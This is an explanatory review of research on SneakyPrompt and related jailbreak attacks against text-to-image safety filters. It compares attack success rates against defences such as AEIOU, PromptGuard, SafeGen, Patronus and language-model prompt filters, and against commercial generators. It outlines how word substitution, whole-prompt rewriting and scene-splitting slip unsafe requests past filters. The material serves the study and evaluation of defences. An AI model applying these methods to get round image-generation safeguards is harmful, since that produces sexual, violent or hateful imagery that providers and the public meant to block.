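The SneakyPrompt percentages are consistent with a set of 103 prompts, with AEIOU missing one and GuardT2I missing twelve. The standard version of AEIOU was trained on adversarial prompts, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but the version trained without them missed only two. OpenAI's filter scored much worse here than in the GuardT2I tests because its threshold was far more lenient, so it blocked only one harmless caption in a thousand.

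AEIOU's false-alarm rate would probably be higher in practice than in this test. The harmless prompts were captions of everyday photographs, and Wang and colleagues had removed any that contained sensitive words. Real users also include such words in harmless prompts, for instance about medicine or art history, and those are the harmless prompts a filter is most likely to block.

Wang and colleagues warn that a defence that resists one family of attacks may not resist another. Their results support this for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, which they place in three different families. Latent Guard, a filter that also reads embeddings, caught more than three-quarters of MMA-Diffusion's prompts but less than a quarter of SneakyPrompt's. Aliyun's filter caught more than half of Ring-A-Bell's prompts and none of SneakyPrompt's.

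They then ran SneakyPrompt's search against Stable Diffusion 1.4 with AEIOU installed, using 100 of the original unsafe prompts, and it produced no unsafe pictures. Against the same model with only a check for sensitive words, the attack succeeded 46% of the time according to human judges and 48% according to a classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute AEIOU's result to SneakyPrompt replacing only a few words, which leaves the prompt's overall meaning, and so its score, largely intact.

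Of the tests described here, this one gives the strongest evidence that a filter can stop SneakyPrompt, because the search could adapt and still failed. Zero successes out of 100 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%, and a longer search might do better. The result is also weak evidence about other attacks. An adaptive version of MMA-Diffusion, which had a copy of the text encoder and knowledge of the defence, succeeded against AEIOU 28% to 31% of the time. Adding 25 of the successful prompts to AEIOU's training data reduced that to 6% to 7%.

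### PromptGuard

The other defences let every prompt through and try to make the resulting picture safe. In *PromptGuard*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a "soft prompt", a list of numbers that acts like an extra word but corresponds to no real one. The system attaches it to the end of every user's prompt and leaves the image model unchanged.

To train it, they took unsafe pictures and edited each one to make a safe version with the same layout. A diffusion model learns to draw by predicting the noise that someone has added to a picture, so a large prediction error means that it draws that kind of picture badly. In outline, the training for unsafe prompts minimises

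$$\mathcal{L}_m=-\lambda E_{\text{unsafe}}+(1-\lambda)E_{\text{safe}}$$

where $E_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the error on the original picture and $E_{\text{safe}}$ the error on the edited one. This makes the model worse at drawing the unsafe version and better at the safe one. A separate term preserves its performance on harmless prompts. Yuan and colleagues trained one soft prompt each for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then joined the four together.

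The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training pushes away from unsafe pictures. For sexual content, raising it from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the share of unsafe pictures from 38.5% to 3.5%, but pictures from harmless prompts then matched those prompts less closely. This decline was smaller in the finished system, whose average CLIP score on harmless prompts was 25.96, against 26.52 for the unprotected model.

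Yuan and colleagues tested PromptGuard against two variants of SneakyPrompt, one using only natural words and one using invented pseudo-words. An image classifier flagged 0.00% of PromptGuard's pictures as unsafe for the natural-word prompts and 1.51% for the pseudo-word prompts, compared with 52.26% and 46.23% for unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. When a model that interprets images rated the pictures instead, PromptGuard's rates were 0.50% and 1.01%. The similar rates on the unprotected model are further evidence that SneakyPrompt does not depend on made-up words.

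This test appears to have reused existing prompts, since Yuan and colleagues treat the two variants as fixed sets and do not describe a separate search against each defence. The near-zero scores therefore show that PromptGuard handles rewordings it did not see in training, but not how it would fare against a search that could observe its pictures and keep trying.

### SafeGen and Patronus

SafeGen and Patronus change the image model itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) designed SafeGen to remove sexual imagery from the model whatever the prompt. Yuchen Yang was also SneakyPrompt's lead author. Many erasure methods weaken the link between certain words and pictures, which an attacker may get around by using different words. SafeGen instead alters the self-attention layers, which relate the parts of a picture to one another and do not read the prompt, so in principle rewording should not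 help. According to its abstract, SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content.

Anyone who downloads an open model can delete its filter or retrain it on unsafe pictures. To address this, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, put the safeguard in the decoder, the last part of the model, which turns compressed features into a visible image. They trained the decoder to output a blank for unsafe features and process harmless ones as before. They then hardened both the decoder and the diffusion model by repeatedly simulating an attacker who retrains a copy, and adjusting the original so that the retrained copy still fails to produce unsafe images.

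Li, Pang and colleagues generated five pictures for each SneakyPrompt prompt and asked four people to judge them. A prompt counted as a success if any of its pictures was unsafe. The attack success rate was 3% against Patronus, 5% against ESD, 16% against SafeGen and 47% against unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. The 60% reported for the medium setting of SLD looks wrong, because it would make that defence worse than none, while an automatic classifier's results in the same test were better for it than for the unprotected model.

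SafeGen's 16% is well above what its headline result would suggest, and its ranking depends on the attack. It did better than ESD on MMA-Diffusion's prompts, with an attack success rate of 10% compared with 28%. On the handwritten I2P prompts, the rate was 40%, the same as for the unprotected model. Xinfeng Li, who led the SafeGen work, was also a joint first author of both the Patronus and PromptGuard papers, so the comparisons were not made by outsiders.

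Li, Pang and colleagues replayed SneakyPrompt prompts. Their adaptive tests instead used attackers who retrain the model. ESD was compromised after about two rounds of retraining and SafeGen after about ten, but Patronus withstood 500 rounds with 2,000 unsafe samples, which makes it much safer to release openly. These tests don't measure whether a new SneakyPrompt search would beat the 3%, because someone searching for prompts doesn't change the model's parameters.

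### Does SneakyPrompt work on erased models?

Yuchen Yang and colleagues claimed, without testing it, that the attack also works on concept-erased models. This is hard to check because their definition of the attack starts from a blocked prompt, and these models don't block prompts. *SafeGuider* (2025), which presents another defence, found that ESD, SLD and SafeGen returned an image for every harmless prompt, because they change how images are generated and never refuse a prompt.

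Later researchers therefore measured success by the images produced instead of the bypass rate. Most reused prompts that SneakyPrompt had found against other systems. Yang, Gao and colleagues did this in the GuardT2I tests and got success rates of 28.57% on ESD, 58.24% on SLD's medium setting and 41.76% on its strong setting. Li, Pang and colleagues got only 5% on ESD. The two tests used different base models and judges, and probably different prompts, so the nearly sixfold gap is weak evidence about ESD itself.

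Wang and colleagues ran a new SneakyPrompt search against ESD, a concept-erasure method, then fed the resulting prompts back into the model and counted the unsafe images. The attack succeeded 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 46% to 48% without ESD.

These figures don't measure whether rewording the prompts made any difference. Erasure is imperfect, so unaltered prompts sometimes produce unsafe pictures too. Measuring the attack's effect requires comparing its success rate with that of the unaltered prompts on the same model. Hsu and colleagues made that comparison on ESD and found no gain from the attack.

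Yuan and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for replayed prompts. For their sexual category, they used SneakyPrompt's original prompts unaltered and judged the pictures with the same image classifier.

| Defence | Original prompts | SneakyPrompt, natural words | SneakyPrompt, pseudo-words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 71.17% | 52.26% | 46.23% |
| Stable Diffusion's own filter | 15.67% | 20.10% | 20.10% |
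| SLD, strong | 41.83% | 25.63% | 23.62% |
| SLD, maximum | 36.33% | 23.62% | 15.58% |
| UCE | 1.83% | 3.02% | 4.02% |
| SafeGen | 2.20% | 15.08% | 13.57% |
| PromptGuard | 1.50% | 0.00% | 1.51% |

With no defence, SneakyPrompt's rewordings produced fewer unsafe pictures than the original prompts, so rewording loses some of the unsafe meaning. Against Stable Diffusion's own filter, which the attack was designed to get past, the rewordings produced slightly more. Against SLD, they produced fewer. Against UCE, which edits the model's parameters to erase chosen concepts, they produced slightly more, but this result depends on the judge used. With Yuan and colleagues' second judge, the rate was 11.33% for the originals and 9.05% and 11.56% for the rewordings.

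SafeGen is the exception. Its share of unsafe pictures rose from 2.20% to about 14%, and the second judge also found a large rise, from 11.50% to about 21%. This is odd for a defence that is supposed to ignore the prompt's wording. Yuan and colleagues had retrained SafeGen into separate models for different kinds of content, which could explain some of the rise if the two tests used different models. But Li, Pang and colleagues found a similar success rate of 16% for SneakyPrompt's prompts on the publicly released model, so the higher figure at least doesn't seem to come from the retraining.

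The claim is therefore true of at most some erased models. Replayed SneakyPrompt prompts seem to weaken SafeGen, but they did worse than plain requests against SLD, and the released search gained nothing on ESD. A version of the search that checked the generated images instead of relying on refusals would be a fairer test and might well succeed more often.

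## SneakyPrompt on newer and commercial image generators

The original paper tested SneakyPrompt on one commercial service, DALL-E 2, and reported a bypass rate of 57.15%. Researchers have since run it on commercial generators from 2025 and 2026, but they used different kinds of request and mostly judged the pictures instead of counting refusals. Their results range from almost no gain over the unaltered request to a gain of 40 percentage points.

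### Harmful text inside pictures

Recent generators, unlike older ones, can write legible paragraphs inside a picture. Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Pixels*, studied whether this ability lets people obtain harmful text, such as a picture of a whiteboard with instructions for a crime written on it. They took 50 requests from AdvBench and 100 from MaliciousInstruct, two collections made for testing chatbots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, transcribed and then judged the text in each picture. An attempt counted as a success only if the text was both harmful and relevant to the request. On a sample of pictures, 92.5% of GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority view of three volunteers.

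Five of the seven generators were commercial. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Generator | AdvBench, unaltered | AdvBench, SneakyPrompt | MaliciousInstruct, unaltered | MaliciousInstruct, SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Nano Banana 2 | 30% | 30% | 24% | 26% |
| Google Nano Banana Pro | 26% | 30% | 21% | 24% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1.5 | 24% | 30% | 21% | 20% |
| OpenAI GPT Image 1 | 26% | 28% | 19% | 21% |
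| ByteDance Seedream 4.5 | 34% | 36% | 28% | 33% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (open) | 34% | 36% | 27% | 29% |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 32% | 38% | 25% | 30% |
| Average | 29.4% | 32.6% | 23.6% | 26.1% |

SneakyPrompt raised the success rate over unaltered requests by an average of 3.1 percentage points on AdvBench, or fewer than two of the 50 requests per generator, and by 2.6 points on MaliciousInstruct. It did better in 12 of the 14 comparisons, so the gain may be real, but a method without any search nearly matched it. Ying and colleagues also tried a fixed instruction to write the answer out in the picture, which succeeded in 28.0% of all 1,050 attempts, compared with 28.3% for SneakyPrompt and 25.5% for the unaltered requests.

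Yang and colleagues did not build SneakyPrompt for this task. Its search favours pictures with high CLIP similarity to the original request. That score mostly reflects a picture's general content, so a legible, correct answer may score no higher than a blurred one. Replacing words can also make the request harder for the generator to answer. These results therefore show that SneakyPrompt is of little use for obtaining harmful text, but they are weak evidence about whether it could get sexual or violent pictures from the same services.

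### Hateful pictures

*CollageAttack* (Mou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gain. The researchers submitted 200 entries from a public hate-speech dataset to three commercial generators and two open ones, first unaltered and then after several attacks, including SneakyPrompt. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check the images for explicit, implied and contextual signs of harm, so an image could count as a success without legible text.

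| Generator | Pictures returned, unaltered | Harmful, unaltered | Pictures returned, SneakyPrompt | Harmful, SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Wan2.7-Image-Pro | 184 | 27 (13.5%) | 145 | 108 (54.0%) |
| ByteDance Seedream 5.0 Lite | 185 | 63 (31.5%) | 196 | 135 (67.5%) |
| OpenAI GPT-Image-2 | 15 | 7 (3.5%) | 169 | 38 (19.0%) |
| FLUX.2 dev (open) | 200 | 88 (44.0%) | 200 | 151 (75.5%) |
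| HiDream (open) | 196 | 32 (16.0%) | 196 | 43 (21.5%) |

The percentages are shares of all 200 attempts. The attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 47.5% overall and from 16.2% to 46.8% on the three commercial generators.

GPT-Image-2 is the closest parallel to the DALL-E 2 experiment because it refused nearly all the unaltered requests. SneakyPrompt got a picture from it 84.5% of the time, higher than its bypass rate on DALL-E 2. But most of those pictures were harmless because the requests usually lost their hateful content when the attack altered them. The pictures' average harm score was 1.29 out of 10, against 3.2 for the few pictures that the unaltered requests produced.

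The large gains on Wan, Seedream and FLUX.2 need a different explanation, since those models rarely or never refused the unaltered requests. If the search had stopped at the first picture, as Hsu and colleagues found on erased models, it should have gained nothing on FLUX.2. Part of the gain may come from extra tries rather than from the rewording, because SneakyPrompt can generate several pictures and keep one that matches the original wording well, whereas the unaltered requests appear to have had one try each. The CLIP scores fit this explanation, since SneakyPrompt's pictures matched the source text clearly better than the unaltered requests' pictures did on Wan, Seedream and FLUX.2, but only slightly better on HiDream, where the gain was also small.

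Two further problems make the exact figures doubtful. First, when GPT-4.1 judged a picture harmless, Mou and colleagues had it check again, up to three checks in total, and counted the picture as harmful if any check found it so. They acknowledge that this may inflate the scores. It could favour SneakyPrompt in particular on GPT-Image-2, where GPT-4.1 had 169 SneakyPrompt pictures to judge but only 15 from the unaltered requests. Second, the paper's counts disagree. A separate comparison lists 73 SneakyPrompt pictures for Wan and 100 for Seedream, fewer than the number of successes reported for each. It lists 91 for GPT-Image-2, rather than 169. The comparison may have used only some of the pictures, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

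### A recent figure from an old model

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested manually written requests that present unsafe content as innocent. These succeeded 49% to 74% of the time on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with 150 attempts per request type on each system. The paper also reports SneakyPrompt's attack success rate as 37.9% with four images per prompt and 20.2% with one, averaged over three image detectors.

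Mustafa and colleagues ran the SneakyPrompt comparison only on an old version of Stable Diffusion (1.4 according to the text, 1.5 according to the table), so the study has no SneakyPrompt result for a current commercial service. On that old model, all five types of handwritten request beat SneakyPrompt on every detector when each prompt had four pictures. This suggests that an attacker may not need an automated search, at least against a weak filter.

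### Filters built on language models

Many newer filters use a language model to judge the prompt. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *GhostPrompt* that these filters have made word-level changes "largely ineffective". They started from the 200 unsafe prompts of the original SneakyPrompt experiment and generated pictures with FLUX.1-schnell, an open model without a filter of its own. They placed several text filters in front of it, including two small classifiers and three language models: ShieldLM, which is trained to detect unsafe text, and the general-purpose models DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1.

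The table gives the bypass rates. The DACA attack uses a language model to split an unsafe scene into harmless-looking descriptions, and GhostPrompt uses one to rewrite the prompt repeatedly.

| Filter | Kind | SneakyPrompt | MMA-Diffusion | DACA | GhostPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | small classifier | 14.5% | 17.5% | 28.5% | 31.0% |
| Detoxify | small classifier | 62.1% | 5.5% | 95.0% | 97.5% |
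| ShieldLM | language model | 8.9% | 26.0% | 79.2% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | language model | 10.5% | 25.5% | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | language model | 34.7% | 84.5% | 79.2% | 97.0% |

SneakyPrompt scores 12.5% against ShieldLM in the abstract, but 8.9% in the results table and a later version of the paper. Both figures are low, and Chen and colleagues report that the search still failed after 50 generations.

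SneakyPrompt has to hide a prompt's unsafe words while keeping the picture close to the original request. It can do both against a word list, but the two aims conflict when a filter judges the meaning of the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 20 words, two of which are on a banned list. Once an attacker replaces those two, the prompt passes the list. But the other 18 words still describe the people, the setting and what is going on, and a language model can infer the missing part from them much as a person would. Changing more words would risk moving the picture too far from the original request. Wang and colleagues explained SneakyPrompt's failure against AEIOU in a similar way.

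An attack can still succeed when the filter and the image generator interpret the same prompt differently. MMA-Diffusion's prompts are often garbled, and GPT-4.1 let 84.5% of them through, probably because it couldn't interpret them. GhostPrompt's fluent rewordings did even better. Language-model filters therefore seem to be a good defence against SneakyPrompt, but a much weaker one against attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

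The evidence only partly fits this explanation. SneakyPrompt got past GPT-4.1 about a third of the time, so "largely ineffective" is too strong. It also scored only 14.5% against the small text classifier, while the original paper reported 78.84% against a filter of the same kind. *Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which presents another attack, reports 19.0% against such a classifier, with a limit of 1,000 queries. SneakyPrompt therefore did much worse in both later studies even when the filter had no language model. The cause is unknown, and it may also account for some of SneakyPrompt's poor results against ShieldLM.

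A filter also has to let ordinary requests through, and Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the language models do. Ying and colleagues measured this for their own filter, which uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash to check whether a prompt has a hidden harmful purpose. It blocked 3 of 100 ordinary picture captions and 1 of 100 exam questions, and caught 78 of 100 prompts from I2P. The check usually took under two seconds. The false-alarm rates are encouraging, but the captions are an easy test, as they were for AEIOU. Ying and colleagues did not test the filter on SneakyPrompt's prompts.

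### What tests of live services can't show

Such findings are hard to carry over to a commercial service like DALL-E 3. In the DALL-E 3 test in *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025), SneakyPrompt came second, behind only the study's own attack, even though a language model is part of the service's defence. Citing OpenAI, the paper lists five safeguards: ChatGPT can refuse the request, a blacklist catches certain terms, the system rewrites the prompt, and separate classifiers check the prompt and the picture.

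*Token-Level Constraint Boundary Search for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* also reports high success rates for SneakyPrompt on DALL-E 3. With four images per prompt, SneakyPrompt succeeded on 73.3% of prompts according to one image detector and 53.3% according to another.

The choice of prompts could account for part of those scores. The test used 30 prompts on six themes, including politics and discrimination, and DALL-E 3 may accept some of them unaltered. The test did not include the same prompts without an attack. The closest thing to a control was a set of 30 handwritten prompts from I2P, which scored 60.0% and 23.3% on the two detectors. The sample is also small, and 22 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 86%.

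Even a large, well-controlled test would not show which safeguard blocked a prompt. Companies don't publish the details of their filters, so Mustafa and colleagues could only outline a typical system. The prompt goes through a keyword check and then a check of its meaning, the model generates a picture, and a last filter inspects the result. Any stage can reject the request, and the user may see the same error message whichever one does. When Chen and colleagues tried GhostPrompt on DALL-E 3, they listed its text filter and its image filter as "unknown" and entered the same bypass rate, 84.0%, for both.

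This matters for SneakyPrompt because its search treats a refusal as a sign that the wording needs to change. If the image filter caused the refusal, the wording may have been fine, and another picture from the same prompt might have passed. A harmless picture is also ambiguous, because the attack may have lost the unsafe meaning, the service may have rewritten the prompt to remove it, or the company may have trained the model not to draw such things. Any of these could explain why SneakyPrompt got many pictures from GPT-Image-2 but few harmful ones.

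Results can also depend on how researchers access a service, because a test through a programming interface may skip safeguards that people meet in the chatbot, such as ChatGPT's own refusals. Companies also update their filters without notice, sometimes under the same model name, so a score describes a service only at the time of the test. In 2023, for example, PetaPixel found that SneakyPrompt's published words no longer worked on DALL-E.

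Submitting the unaltered requests over the same period partly addresses the problem, because any change in the filters then affects both sets of results. Ying and colleagues and Mou and colleagues both did this, which makes their gains more informative than the DALL-E 3 scores. Identifying which safeguard stopped a given prompt would require the company's own records.
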